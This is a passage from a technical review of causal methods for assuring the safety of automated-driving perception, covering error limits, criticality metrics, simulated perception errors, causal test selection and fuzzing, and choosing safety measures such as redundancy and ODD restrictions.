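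The limit on speed error follows from the limit on position error. If the vehicle ahead drives at 120 km/h and the system estimates 130 km/h, that vehicle can stop in about 16 metres less than the system expects. The largest acceptable speed error is therefore about 10 km/h.

These limits permit a serious crash, and they depend heavily on the severity developers choose to accept. If the maximum impact speed were 10 km/h, the same calculation would allow a position error of only about 0.6 metres.

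For missed vehicles, Yu and colleagues use recordings of motorway traffic to simulate what would happen if the following car failed to detect the vehicle ahead for a given time. They determine how often a collision would result at each distance, then choose a limit for each distance band so that the total stays within 0.68 per million hours and the tests require as little driving as possible. The table gives some of the limits for misses that last one second.

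| Distance to the vehicle ahead | Acceptable misses per million hours |
|---|---|
| 0 to 25 m | 5.08 |
| 25 to 50 m | 5.87 |
| 75 to 100 m | 82.3 |
| 125 to 150 m | 465 |
| 175 to 200 m | 1,560 |

The limit for the nearest band is about 300 times as strict as the one for the farthest. A single limit for the whole range would be either too lax nearby or needlessly strict far away.

The figures rest on disputable assumptions. The distances come from human drivers, but an automated car that keeps larger gaps could tolerate more misses, which is Putze and colleagues' objection about probabilities that depend on the system. The calculation also compares the rate of dangerous misses with the acceptable risk as if every such miss led to harm, which makes the limits stricter than necessary. However, it understates the risk by leaving out ghost objects. It does so on the grounds that a car that responds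 to them according to RSS has a low risk of collision, but in the example with sun and fog, all the harm came from braking for ghost objects.

Yu and colleagues then use Shapley values to divide the requirement for the whole perception system among its parts. Shapley values, a method from game theory, split a joint result according to each participant's average contribution. In their test case, a tracker combines detections from a camera and a lidar. To keep the tracker's misses within the limit for 25 to 50 metres, the camera's detector can miss at most 9.67% of objects and the lidar's detector at most 3.49%.

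Yu and colleagues' check of this last step is not convincing. In 1,000 trials with 5,793 images each, the tracker missed an object in one image in 65 of the trials and in two images in another 12. They report a miss rate of 1.38 in 10,000 and conclude that the tracker meets the requirement. The published counts give about 1.5 in 100,000, and both rates are numerically above the limit of 5.87 in a million. The units also differ, because the limit is per hour of driving and the miss rates are per image. At ten images per second, 1.5 misses in 100,000 images is about one missed image every two hours. A single missed image rarely matters, but the check does not show how often the tracker loses a vehicle for a full second.

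### Criticality metrics in place of harm

Injuries are too rare to count in tests, so many causal studies measure a criticality metric instead. In Neurohr's simulation, for example, a car goes straight on at a three-armed junction at 25 to 60 km/h while a cyclist turns left across its path at 10 to 25 km/h, ignoring the car's right of way. Up to seven parked cars can block the view. The car has a front camera with YOLOv4, a neural network for detecting objects, and the metric is the deceleration the car needs to avoid a collision.

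Occlusion had the largest of the effects reported earlier, averaging 2.01 m/s² over the 900 runs. The effect of low light compared with bright light was 0.85 m/s². Going from bright to medium light accounted for 0.44 m/s² of this, and going from medium to low light accounted for the other 0.41 m/s².

An average like this can hide dangerous cases. With occlusion, the car had to brake at about 4.5 m/s² on average, while a car on a dry road can brake at about 8 m/s². If every run with occlusion required 4.5 m/s², the car could avoid every collision. If 90% of the runs required 4 m/s² and 10% required 9 m/s², the average would be the same, but the car could not avoid a collision in one run out of ten. Engineers can bring the metric closer to risk by using the share of runs in which the required braking exceeds the limit as the outcome in the causal graph.

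The average also depends on the mix of runs. For simplicity, Neurohr drew all speeds from their range with equal probability. At a given distance, the required deceleration grows with the square of the speed, so it is nearly six times as high at 60 km/h as at 25 km/h. On a street where most cars drive at 30 km/h, occlusion would probably have a smaller average effect.

Required deceleration also does not account for the road surface. A deceleration of 4.5 m/s² is not a problem on dry asphalt, but it exceeds the roughly 3.9 m/s² that tyres can deliver at a friction coefficient of 0.4. Even if a simulator modelled slippery roads, this metric would therefore not capture the full danger of rain. The combined metric from *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving*, described earlier, avoids this problem because it accounts for the available braking.

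Other metrics have the opposite problem and rate almost every situation as critical. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) applied several metrics to simulated accident scenes, since real accident records lack details such as the speeds and sizes of vehicles. Two of the metrics classed nearly 100% of cases as critical, so they are useless for telling conditions apart. The paper also notes that there is no standard way to label a situation as critical, so researchers have no agreed labels to test a metric against. Agreement between metrics is weak evidence that they are valid. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics*, the rank correlations between established metrics were all above 0.69, but metrics that use the same distances and speeds can agree and still predict injuries badly.

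*Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of the field, suggests combining metrics that measure different aspects of danger. One combination for urban intersections counts the required acceleration only if, by a second, time-based metric, the two road users would come close to meeting. This excludes cases where a car would in theory have to brake hard for a cyclist who will be gone long before it arrives.

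None of this establishes how much the probability of injury rises as a metric rises. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) looks for conditions that precede a rise in two metrics, and finds an occlusion shortly before a critical encounter in one recorded scenario. The paper states that its approach assumes the metrics are valid. Neurohr also leaves open whether criticality metrics can stand in for the risk of harm, and if so, which ones. For now, developers can reasonably use a metric to find conditions that deserve a closer look, but they cannot compare its value with a limit on injuries.

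### Injecting perception errors into a simulation

Neurohr's simulation created camera images and ran a real detector on them, which takes a lot of computing power. Many large-scale simulations skip this step and give the driving software a correct list of all visible objects, so they never test it with perception errors. *A Causal Probabilistic Framework for Perception-Informed Closed-Loop Simulation of Autonomous Driving* (Fei, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) uses a Bayesian network to add camera errors to such a list. The team comes mainly from Volvo Cars, the Dutch research organisation TNO and the driving software company Zenseact.

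The first of the network's three causal chains leads from a loss of contrast between an object and its background to the detector missing the object. Fog lowers this contrast more at greater distances, and raindrops, spray and scratches on the lens lower it further. The sensor then adds noise, especially in the dark. As a rule of thumb, the detector usually fails if the contrast is below 10 on a normalised scale and usually succeeds if it is above 30. For the ratio of contrast to noise, the corresponding limits are 3 and 6.

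Suppose an object has an initial contrast of 60 and the visibility in fog is 100 metres. By the fog formula given earlier, its contrast falls to 30 at 23 metres and to 10 at about 60 metres. The camera would then usually detect the object within 23 metres, usually miss it beyond 60, and might or might not detect it in between.

A second causal chain concerns image sharpness. Raindrops on the lens and hot air above the road blur an object's outline, so the object looks larger or smaller in the image than it should, and the system misjudges its size and distance. A drop that covers only part of the object distorts it on one side.

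The third chain produces merged objects. Detectors often draw several boxes around the same vehicle, so a filter deletes a box if it overlaps too much with one with a higher confidence score. Overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two equally tall boxes are 100 and 80 pixels wide and share 70 pixels of width, the overlap is 70/110, or 64%. With a threshold of 60%, the filter would delete one even if the boxes belong to different vehicles. The network then removes one vehicle from the list and changes the size and position of the other.

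At every time step, the network receives the current conditions and the correct object list, and calculates the probability of each error. The program uses these probabilities to alter the list at random before passing it to the driving software. The simulation is closed-loop, meaning the car's reaction changes the situation at the next step. Fei and colleagues tested a driver assistance function in three scenarios.

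| Scenario | Injected errors | Reaction of the car |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary car ahead in the dark | The car ahead disappears repeatedly for short periods | Brakes almost exactly as with perfect perception |
| Moving car ahead in fog and rain | Short losses, fluctuating size and distance | Keeps almost the same speed, but its acceleration becomes uneven |
| Car ahead changes lane and reveals another | The two cars merge into one wide object that seems closer | Brakes needlessly and loses speed |

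Perception was unreliable in all three scenarios, but only the merged objects clearly changed the car's speed. The speed control evidently smooths over brief losses but brakes when a wide object suddenly seems closer. A test of the camera alone could not have revealed this difference. To estimate the risk from this hazardous braking, engineers would also need to know how often such lane changes lead to merged objects, how often another vehicle is close behind, and how often someone gets hurt.

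The finding about brief losses may partly result from how the simulation creates errors. Fei and colleagues describe no link between the random draws at successive time steps. If the draws are independent, with ten steps per second and a miss probability of 50%, only about one in 1,000 one-second periods would consist entirely of misses. Long runs of misses are the dangerous ones, and a real camera in the dark may lose a car for much longer because the darkness lasts.

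The team also did not calibrate the network on data from a real camera. The probabilities come from physical relationships and engineering assumptions, which the paper presents as a proof of concept. Fei and colleagues write that injecting such errors makes simulations agree much better with physical tests, but they report no comparison of the two. An earlier study they build on did compare simulations with track tests, but those simulations used perfect perception. The three scenarios are therefore good evidence about which errors this driving function can tolerate, but they cannot show how often a real camera makes those errors.

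Neurohr requires a simulation, including its models of the environment, to be valid for the context under study, and adds that simulation alone cannot provide real knowledge. Neurohr's result for heavy rain was a change of only −0.03 m/s². An engineer who did not know that the simulator lacked the effect of rain could have taken this result as proof that rain is harmless.

Werling and colleagues reduce this problem by simulating less. They measure the detection distances of the real sensors on a test track and use the simulation mainly to combine them with traffic data and models of braking and injury. Later, they repeat some of the simulated encounters with the actual vehicle and compare the results. However, engineers cannot schedule dense fog or a low sun for a track test. A model like that of Fei and colleagues could fill such gaps once it is calibrated. It does not yet include glare,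 which the team lists as future work, so engineers could not use it for the cyclist in low sun.

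## Choosing scenarios and tests

A simulator or test track runs only the scenarios that engineers choose, and there are always too many possible scenarios to run them all. Even the two-sensor network, with three object sizes, three degrees of occlusion, three traffic densities and two distances, has 54 combinations of conditions. ISO 21448 makes scenario-based testing the accepted practice, but Birkemeyer and Schaefer find in *Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* that the standard lacks details on how to select the scenarios. A causal model can guide the selection because it shows which conditions affect which component, and by how much.

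### Factors that a test can leave out

Engineers can leave a factor out of a test if the causal graph has no directed path from it to the outcome. Suppose a camera misses more cyclists on cold days only because the sun is lower in winter. Engineers using the graph would vary the height of the sun instead of wasting tests on different temperatures, as they might if they relied on correlations.

A test can also leave out a factor that acts only through variables the test already fixes. In the two-sensor network, traffic density affects the first sensor only by changing how often objects are occluded. Once a test fixes an object's size and occlusion, the first sensor's miss rate is the same in dense and light traffic. The first sensor therefore needs tests for 9 combinations of size and occlusion, and the second for 6 combinations of traffic density and distance. The fusion step needs 4 tests,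 because each sensor has either found or missed the object. These 19 tests of single components replace 54 tests of the whole system.

### How many tests the network saves

The saving is larger than these numbers show, because a component's error rate is much higher than the system's and so takes fewer trials to measure. By the rule of three, engineers need about 3/p independent trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below p. This is the mileage formula from the first section, with trials in place of kilometres. The system misses about 1.9 in 10,000 objects, while each sensor misses somewhat more than 1 in 100.

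| Tested part | Combinations | Rate to rule out | Failure-free trials per combination | Total trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system | 54 | 1.9 in 10,000 | 15,800 | 850,000 |
| First sensor | 9 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 2,700 |
| Second sensor | 6 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1,800 |

If each of the two sensors misses fewer than 1 in 100 objects in every combination, the fusion table implies that the system misses fewer than 1 in 10,000. About 4,500 sensor trials would then replace 850,000 system trials.

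This comparison needs correcting because 15 separate estimates, each at 95% confidence, guarantee only 25% confidence overall. ISO 21448, as Betschinske and colleagues explain, adds up the error probabilities of combined estimates, and 15 errors of 5% sum to 75%. To reach 95% overall, engineers need about 570 trials per combination, or about 8,600 in total. The same kind of correction raises the whole-system test to about two million trials, so the ratio between the two totals hardly changes.

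The rule of three also gives only the minimum number of trials, because it assumes that no misses occur. A sensor that misses exactly 1% of objects would complete 300 trials without a miss only about 5% of the time, and in this network the second sensor misses 6.4% of distant objects in dense traffic. Engineers will usually have to estimate the rate by counting misses. About 100 misses determine a rate to within roughly 20%. Collecting that many takes about 540,000 objects for the whole system, but only 6,700 for the first sensor and 8,200 for the second, and the same recordings can be used for both sensors.

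The fusion step is easy to overlook because its table has only four rows. In about 97% of cases, both sensors find the object, and the model assumes that fusion never loses it. If fusion lost 1 in 10,000 of these objects, the system's misses would rise by about half. Showing that the loss is no more than 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 trials without a failure, far more than the sensors need. Engineers can run these trials on a computer by giving the fusion software pairs of object lists. If the software follows a simple fixed rule, they can check the rule directly. The network therefore mainly reduces the amount of driving and labelling rather than computation.

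### When both sensors share a cause of error

This assumes that the network contains every condition that impairs both sensors. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of objects. If the errors are independent, both miss the same object in 1 of 10,000 encounters. Suppose instead that spray from lorries is present in 1% of encounters, that each sensor then misses half of the objects independently of the other, and that it misses about 0.5% otherwise. Each sensor still misses about 1% overall, so testing them separately gives the same results as before, but both now miss the same object in about 25 of 10,000 encounters.

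Even a weak dependence matters. If two sensors each miss a share p of objects and their errors have the correlation ρ, the probability that both miss the same object is:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 1%, a correlation of only 0.01 doubles the probability that both sensors miss the object, from 1 to 2 in 10,000. To rule out a correlation this small without further assumptions, engineers would need about 15,000 joint encounters in which the sensors never both miss the object, about as many as a direct test of the system requires in one combination. Data from a small test therefore cannot justify the independence assumption the test relies on, so engineers have to justify it from knowledge of how the sensors work and what they have in common.

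Betschinske and colleagues therefore allow the use of redundancy only if the components share no failure modes, or if the statistical model accounts for the shared ones. They mention the beta-binomial model, which can represent dependent sensor errors, but engineers still have to find out how strong the dependence is.

If the engineers know about the spray, they can add it to the graph and recover most of the saving. The sensor tables then have 30 rows instead of 15, but the new rows need few trials because misses are frequent in spray. About 100 encounters on a wet test track would produce around 25 double misses.

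Engineers can also use the network to find where a test of the whole system would be most informative. It predicts that the system misses about 30 of 10,000 small, largely hidden and distant objects in dense traffic, compared with 0.06 of 10,000 large, visible and distant objects in light traffic. In 1,000 encounters with the first group, engineers should see about three misses. If the prediction is right, nine or more would occur less than 1% of the time, so that many would suggest that the sensors share a cause of error or that a table in the network is wrong. With an ordinary mix of objects, engineers would need 16,000 encounters to expect three misses. The test can reveal a shared cause only if that cause is present during the test.

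### Where the next test is worth most

Engineers who want to find failures have good reason to test conditions with large effects. If they want to know whether the system is safe enough, a test is most useful where the estimate is uncertain and its value could change the decision.

Suppose the system may miss at most 2.5 of 10,000 objects, and the second sensor has missed 6 of 100 distant objects in dense traffic. Its true miss rate there could be between about 2% and 13%. If the other tables are correct, the system's miss rate is between 1.1 and 3.0 in 10,000, so more tests in this row could decide whether the system passes. In light traffic, the sensor has missed none of 100 distant objects, but its true miss rate could still be as high as 3%. Even at 3%, the system would miss only 2.2 in 10,000, so more tests in light traffic would not change the decision.

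The same idea gives a formula for dividing a fixed number of tests among the rows of a table. To estimate the system's miss rate as precisely as possible, the number of tests in row i should be proportional to:

sᵢ × √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

Here pᵢ is the miss rate in the row, and sᵢ is how strongly the system's miss rate responds to a change in pᵢ. The next table applies the formula to the second sensor.

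| Traffic density and distance | Share of objects | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|
| High, far | 12% | 34% |
| High, close | 28% | 29% |
| Average, close | 21% | 14% |
| Low, close | 21% | 12% |
| Average, far | 9% | 7% |
| Low, far | 9% | 4% |

To reach the same precision, engineers would need 44% more tests if they divided them equally among the rows, and 50% more if they tested objects in proportion to how often they occur in traffic. This saving is useful but small compared with that from testing the sensors separately. The formula also requires the miss rates that the tests are meant to measure, so engineers have to start with a small round of tests in every row and adjust the shares as results come in.

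How engineers should test a pair of conditions depends on whether both affect the same sensor. Heavy occlusion and dense traffic affect different sensors, so separate sensor tests can predict their combined effect if the sensors' errors are otherwise independent. A joint test of these two conditions mainly checks that independence. Distance and traffic density both affect the second sensor, so engineers have to test them together.

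### From expert models to automated search

Early work on causal test selection mostly showed how to fit a causal model into the development process. In *Causal Models to Support Scenario-Based Testing of ADAS* (2024), Maier, Grabinger and colleagues combined data from different sources in a structural causal model of a driver assistance system and used the model for scenario-based testing. Also in 2024, Jiang and colleagues published a method for generating risky scenarios with causal analysis to test visual perception. Gansch and colleagues count both among the few safety studies that use a causal graph to calculate causal effects and not only correlations.

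*CausalOps* (Maier, Schlattl and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the steps with a hypothetical emergency brake assistant. Experts on sensors, motion planning and vehicle physics build the graph in moderated interviews. The developers then turn expectations such as "intense rain makes a crash more likely" into automatic checks of the model. Once the model passes these checks, a safety engineer can use it to estimate the probability of a collision if rain and fog both rise to a certain level. The engineer repeats this for many combinations and passes the worst ones on as test cases. If the model's estimates differ from the simulation results, for example at certain times of day, the team revises the model and starts again. The interviews brought up combinations that specialists in separate departments might have missed.

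*CausalOps* draws on HolmeS3, a Bavarian research project that ran from 2020 to 2023. The software testing company imbus, one of the partners, states without giving a figure that the method significantly reduces testing, because one extreme combination of conditions can replace several milder ones and engineers can test the riskiest combinations first. Replacing the milder tests assumes that performance gets steadily worse as conditions do. A detector may work in the dark, when street lights are on, but fail at dusk, so testing it only in the dark would miss the failure.

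*Risk Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems based on Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) generated 89 high-risk scenarios from 5 starting scenarios in the CARLA simulator. Its causal method needed less time and fewer iterations than the baseline methods.

*Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) gives a more detailed comparison. Its program, Causal-Fuzzer, repeatedly changes the routes and speeds of other vehicles in a simulated scenario and keeps the changes that lead to new or more dangerous situations. It divides the area within 50 metres of the automated car into 32 fields and records at each moment which fields contain a vehicle, what the car does and whether it collides. An algorithm learns a causal graph for each scenario from these records. The program then estimates how strongly each vehicle affects the car and changes the more influential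 vehicles more often. In one example, a vehicle in the next lane has an effect of 0.73 and one in the opposite lane an effect of 0.04, so the first gets about 95% of the weight when the program chooses which vehicle to change.

The team tested Apollo 7.0, an open-source driving system from Baidu, in four types of scenario: following a lane, changing lanes, crossing a junction and turning left at one. Each method ran twice for ten hours in each type of scenario. The baselines were random changes and two established search programs, AV-Fuzzer and DoppelTest. A violation is a collision or a failure to reach the destination.

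| Method | Violations | Distinct causal patterns of violations | Scenarios until the first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.5 | 5.6 | 78.8 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 36.4 | 6.8 | 93.4 |
| DoppelTest | 42.4 | 5.5 | 71.5 |
| Causal-Fuzzer | 98.4 | 12.9 | 32.1 |

Causal-Fuzzer's lead in violations is convincing because it found the most in all four types of scenario. Its causal parts seem to account for much of this lead. Violations fell to 52.6 when the team replaced the causal choice of vehicles with a random one, and to 71.8 when it kept that choice but stopped rewarding new causal patterns.

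The other two columns are weaker evidence. The causal patterns are defined by Causal-Fuzzer's own type of graph, so measuring them favours a program that searches for them. Causal-Fuzzer's lead in finding the first failure comes mostly from lane following, where it needed 7.5 scenarios and DoppelTest needed 147. Without lane following, the averages are 40 and 46. In the lane-change scenario, random testing needed 31 scenarios and Causal-Fuzzer needed 69, because all the nearby vehicles affected the car and Causal-Fuzzer at first had little basis for choosing among them.

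The learned graphs may also be wrong, because the algorithm assumes linear effects and continuous random influences, while most of the program's variables are binary. This matters less here than in a risk estimate, where a wrong graph would produce a wrong miss rate. Here, a wrong graph slows the search, but every violation the search finds has occurred in the simulator.

Engineers can also rank scenario parameters without a causal graph by changing one parameter at a time in a simulator and measuring how much the danger changes, which rules out confounding. *Taming Uncertainty in Critical Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025) combined such a sensitivity analysis with three search methods in a motorway case study. The results suggest that reducing parameter uncertainty helps some methods find critical scenarios without making the tested values less varied. A graph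 is more useful when engineers want to transfer a result to conditions they have not simulated, or test components separately.

### From failures found to remaining risk

Finding 98 violations instead of 42 does not show how safe a car is. The search looks for dangerous situations, so the share of its scenarios that end in a collision is unrelated to the share in traffic. Some of the collisions may not reveal a weakness in the car. In an example from the Causal-Fuzzer study, another vehicle causes the crash.

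Importance sampling can correct for such a selection. Engineers test dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then weight each result by the condition's share in real traffic divided by its share in the tests. In the table for the second sensor, distant objects in dense traffic make up 12% of objects and 34% of tests, so each miss there counts as 0.35 of a miss.

Betschinske and colleagues consider this correction for road tests on deliberately difficult routes, one of the ten ways of reducing test driving that they assessed. They found no published study that quantified the saving. Many properties of a route can affect the car, from its geometry to its traffic, and engineers would need to know how often each combination occurs. Testing on difficult routes was the only approach they gave the lowest rating for both threats to validity and missing links, although they stress that the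 ratings are subjective.

They rate a different approach higher. It splits a rare hazardous behaviour into a more frequent trigger and the probability that the trigger leads to the behaviour. For example, an emergency braking system brakes needlessly only if its software wrongly predicts a collision and then acts on the prediction. In the previous section's example, a car is allowed to brake needlessly once in 200,000 hours, which takes a 600,000-hour test to demonstrate. If at most one in 50 false predictions leads to braking, the car is allowed one false prediction every 4,000 hours. With the 5% error probability divided equally between the two estimates, about 14,800 hours without a false prediction would be enough to demonstrate that rate.

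The "one in 50" is difficult to show. It takes about 184 false predictions that do not lead to braking. At one every 4,000 hours, collecting these on the road would take 740,000 hours, longer than the original test. Betschinske and colleagues discuss a proposal to run the new software on recordings from earlier vehicles. Developers would then have to show that false predictions in the old recordings resemble those of the new system, and there is no established way to do this. As with the fusion step, splitting the problem moves most of the testing to a computer, which is cheaper but requires an additional assumption.

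Some savings in testing come from the statistical method alone. In sequential testing, engineers evaluate the data continuously, so the test can continue after a hazardous event that would end it under the standard scheme. However, the shortest possible test is usually no shorter than in the standard scheme. At a 1% risk of passing an unsafe system, it is shorter only if developers accept a more than 92% chance of failing a system with the safety level they are aiming for.

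Bayesian statistics can also appear to shorten a test. Jeffreys' prior, a common starting assumption, gives more weight to very low event rates than a uniform prior does. If a test records no events and the goal is a 95% probability that the true rate is below the acceptable rate A, Jeffreys' prior reduces the required distance from about 3/A to 1.9/A without any additional evidence. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the uniform prior until there is an accepted method for including prior knowledge.

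### Testing what the model leaves out

The main objection to choosing tests with a causal model is that if the model wrongly leaves out a condition, nobody tests it. In the temperature example, the engineers dropped temperature because the graph had no path from it to the detector. If cold, damp air mists up the camera lens, the graph is missing an arrow, and the tests it selects will never reveal this. Reweighting does not help, because an untested condition has no results to weight. A search that works well may even make things worse, since a long list of failures under known conditions can make the testing look thorough.

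The usual solution is to choose some of the tests without the model. Suppose engineers can run 10,000 tests and draw 2,000 of them at random, with each condition as frequent as in real traffic. If the lens mists up in 1% of encounters and the camera then misses half of the cyclists, the random tests should contain about ten such misses. At the miss rate from the first section, they will also contain about 29 ordinary misses, so the engineers still have to notice what the ten have in common. Adee and Gansch's method for flagging scenes that the model explains badly could help.

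Drawing 2,000 of the 10,000 tests at random from real traffic leaves 8,000 selected tests and increases the margin of error by no more than 12%. The random tests also limit the weights in importance sampling. If a condition makes up 5% of real driving but only 0.1% of the selected tests, each failure in it counts as 50, and a single failure can dominate the result. When a fifth of all tests are random, no weight can exceed 5.

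But a random test can vary only what the test environment contains. Causal-Fuzzer makes half of its changes at random, which protects it against a wrong estimate of a vehicle's influence. All of these changes are to the routes and speeds of other vehicles, so it would not discover a problem with low sun however long it ran. Similarly, a simulator that does not model misted lenses will not reveal the problems they cause, however many random tests are run. Part of the reserve must therefore be real driving in varied places and seasons, where conditions that nobody has listed can also occur.

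Exploratory tests search more actively for new conditions. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, use a language model to write scenarios from descriptions of the system, its requirements and its surroundings. A second language model critiques each scenario, and a simulator runs the improved version. Depending on the result, the program either writes similar scenarios to examine a weakness or tries something new. It then groups the results to identify possible triggering conditions. Hodge and colleagues report that it found more edge cases and hazards in simulation than baseline methods did.

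A language model can suggest conditions that the experts forgot, and engineers can add those to the causal graph. Engineers can use scenarios with these conditions to find failures, but they still need random tests to estimate how much risk remains, because nobody knows how often the suggested scenarios occur in traffic.

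## Choosing safety measures and supporting the safety argument

Once tests confirm that a condition is dangerous, engineers have to decide how to reduce the risk. For the cyclist in low sun, they could stop the car from driving itself at that time of day, shade the camera, retrain the detector, add a radar or make the car slow down. Each measure changes a different part of the causal graph, so engineers have to calculate its effect differently.

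### Where a measure acts in the graph

| Measure | What changes in the network | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the ODD | Some states of a condition no longer occur while the system drives | No automated driving in snow |
| Treat the input | A variable between the condition and the detector takes a new value | A shade over the camera |
| Retrain the detector or replace the sensor | The detector's probability table | More training images with low sun |
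| Add redundancy | A new sensor node and a new fusion table | A radar next to the camera |
| Drive cautiously | The tables that come after the error | A lower speed in fog |

Restricting the ODD selects the drives on which the system is active without changing the weather or the light, so engineers should use the ordinary conditional probability rather than the do-operator. In the example with weather and luminance from Gansch and colleagues, the detector misses 5.5% of objects overall. A car that drove itself only in bright scenes would miss 4.76%, because the rule would also keep it out of most rain and snow. That figure would be wrong for a processing step that brightened every image, which would raise the miss rate to 5.85% because the car would still drive in bad weather.

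Judging by the same tables, excluding rain and snow is a better restriction than the brightness rule. It lowers the miss rate to 3.8% and lets the system operate in 60% of the scenes rather than 40%. Either rule works only if the car recognises the excluded condition in time. Passengers will still want to travel in those conditions, so some of the risk moves to whoever drives them instead.

The benefit of a redundant sensor depends on how many of the objects missed by the other sensors it finds. Suppose engineers add a third sensor to the two-sensor network, and fusion reports an object if any of the three detects it. If the new sensor finds half of the objects that both others miss, the system's misses fall by 49%. A sensor that finds 98% of all objects may still find less than half of those the others miss, because whatever hid an object from two sensors may also hide it from the third.

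Cautious driving limits the damage from the detector's error without correcting the error. In the earlier braking example, a car travelling at 60 km/h with 10 metres left hits the obstacle at about 42 km/h. At 40 km/h, it would stop after 8.8 metres. But a car driving much slower than surrounding traffic may end up with vehicles close behind, so the graph needs arrows from speed to both the close follower and the collision ahead.

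### Safety principles and the check on them

Koopmann and colleagues, in *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving*, describe how to derive a safety measure from a causal graph. They call the result a safety principle, a general rule like those driving schools teach, such as slowing down on a wet road. Once analysts know that a phenomenon has a large enough effect on criticality, they search the graph for variables that also have a large effect and that developers can control, either in the design or while the car drives. The principle sets a permitted range for these variables.

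In their example, rain at freezing temperatures can produce ice, which reduces friction and makes roads slippery. Nobody can control the temperature, but developers can forbid the system to operate when precipitation exceeds one limit and the temperature is below another. Before they adopt the rule, analysts check whether it makes slippery roads less frequent or reduces their effect on the criticality metric. If the reduction is too small, they choose other variables.

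The check can show that a rule reduces exposure less than expected. Suppose, for illustration, that the road is slippery during 3% of driving hours. Rain or snow in freezing weather accounts for one percentage point, ice that formed earlier in the day for another, and wet leaves and standing water for the third. The rule covers only the first, so about two thirds of the slippery hours remain. A rule based on road surface temperature would also cover the older ice, but it would take the car off the road on many dry winter days.

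Koopmann and colleagues contrast such principles with general rules like "always keep a minimum distance from other road users". That rule also improves the metric, but they raise three objections to it. It does not help a car that skids on an icy road with no one else nearby. In a safety case, developers could use it to show only that criticality falls on average, not that they have dealt with a particular danger. It would also make the car drive inefficiently where the danger is absent, for instance by keeping a needless distance from parked cars.

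These are good reasons to want targeted measures, but general ones are more valuable than these reasons imply. A longer gap to the vehicle ahead helps after any late detection, including one whose cause nobody has thought of. A principle derived from a graph can protect only against dangers in the graph, but SOTIF also covers unknown scenarios. The claim in the paper's abstract that such principles "provably reduce" criticality also holds only if the graph and its data are right.

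### Two improvements to the two-sensor network

Suppose engineers can make only one improvement to the two-sensor network. They could halve the rate at which the second sensor misses distant objects in dense traffic, from 6.4% to 3.2%, or the rate at which the first sensor misses small, largely hidden objects, from 4.95% to 2.475%. Gansch and colleagues do not compare these options, but their probability tables contain all the values needed to do so.

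Distant objects in dense traffic make up 12% of all objects. Out of 10,000 objects, the second sensor would therefore miss 38.4 fewer (10,000 × 0.12 × 0.032). Most of these misses did no harm to begin with, because the first sensor found the object. In dense traffic the first sensor misses 1.63%, and the system misses 95% of the objects that both sensors miss:

38.4 × 0.0163 × 0.95 = 0.59

Fusion also occasionally loses an object that only one sensor found, and having fewer such losses brings the total reduction in misses to 0.60 per 10,000 objects. The system's misses fall from 1.86 to 1.27 per 10,000. The table gives the same steps for both improvements.

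| | Second sensor: distant objects in dense traffic | First sensor: small, largely hidden objects |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all objects | 12% | 3.4% |
| Reduction in the miss rate (percentage points) | 3.2 | 2.475 |
| Sensor misses prevented per 10,000 objects | 38.4 | 8.3 |
| Miss rate of the other sensor for these objects | 1.63% | 1.74% |
| System misses prevented per 10,000 objects | 0.60 | 0.14 |
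| System misses that remain per 10,000 objects | 1.27 | 1.73 |
| **Reduction in system misses** | **32%** | **7%** |

The other sensor compensates for missed detections about equally well in both groups of objects. The first option reduces the system's misses more, mainly because distant objects in dense traffic are more than three times as common as small, largely hidden ones. Making both improvements would cut the system's misses by 37%.

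Besides improving fusion, Gansch and colleagues recommend strengthening perception against heavy occlusion in dense traffic and small objects in dense traffic, the two pairs of conditions with the largest relative effects. Yet halving all of the first sensor's misses of heavily occluded objects would cut system misses by only 16%, and halving all its misses of small objects would cut them by 23%. Both reductions are smaller than the 32% from a single row of the second sensor's table. Relative effects are a good guide to where the system is weakest, but engineers who want fewer misses overall should calculate how much each improvement would reduce the total.

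### Costs and false alarms

If money is the only limit, the improvement to the second sensor is better value unless it costs more than 4.3 times as much as the other improvement, because it prevents 4.3 times as many system misses. It could cost that much if it required new hardware and the other improvement required only more training images.

Side effects are harder to include, because the network models only missed objects. Developers often reduce misses by lowering the detector's threshold, which produces more ghosts. In this network, fusion nearly always reports an object that only one sensor has detected, so it would probably pass on most of one sensor's ghosts too. If a missed object leads to harm five times as often as a ghost does, improving the second sensor would be worthwhile only if it added fewer than 3 ghosts per 10,000 objects (5 × 0.60). For the first sensor, the limit would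 be 0.7.

The factor of five may depend on the traffic, because another vehicle is more likely to be close behind when the car brakes for a ghost in dense traffic. Lowering the threshold only in dense traffic would prevent misses where they are most common, but it would also add ghosts where needless braking is most dangerous. To weigh these effects against each other, engineers need a model that includes a node for ghosts and the later steps that lead to harm.

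Retraining may also make the sensor worse in other conditions. If the new version of the second sensor missed 2.2% of close objects in dense traffic instead of 0.8%, the whole benefit would disappear. A much smaller increase would already do more harm than good, because the car has less time to react to a close object.

### Estimating confidence while the car drives

All the measures so far are fixed before release, but a network can also run in the car and estimate from current conditions how far the car can rely on its detector. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, built such a network for automated valet parking, in which the car parks itself after the driver leaves it at a drop-off point. An emergency brake stops the car when the object detector reports an obstacle within a critical distance.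 The safety requirement is that the car must not collide with a pedestrian while the car is moving.

The team first identifies the outside conditions that each of the car's abilities depends on. Detecting an obstacle, for example, depends on the weather, the angle of the sun and the lighting. The team then takes a hazard, such as the failure to detect an object, and lists the events that lead to it and follow from it. They use a fault tree to break these events down into measurable conditions with limits. Fog, for instance, has five grades, and in the worst grade visibility is below 60 metres.

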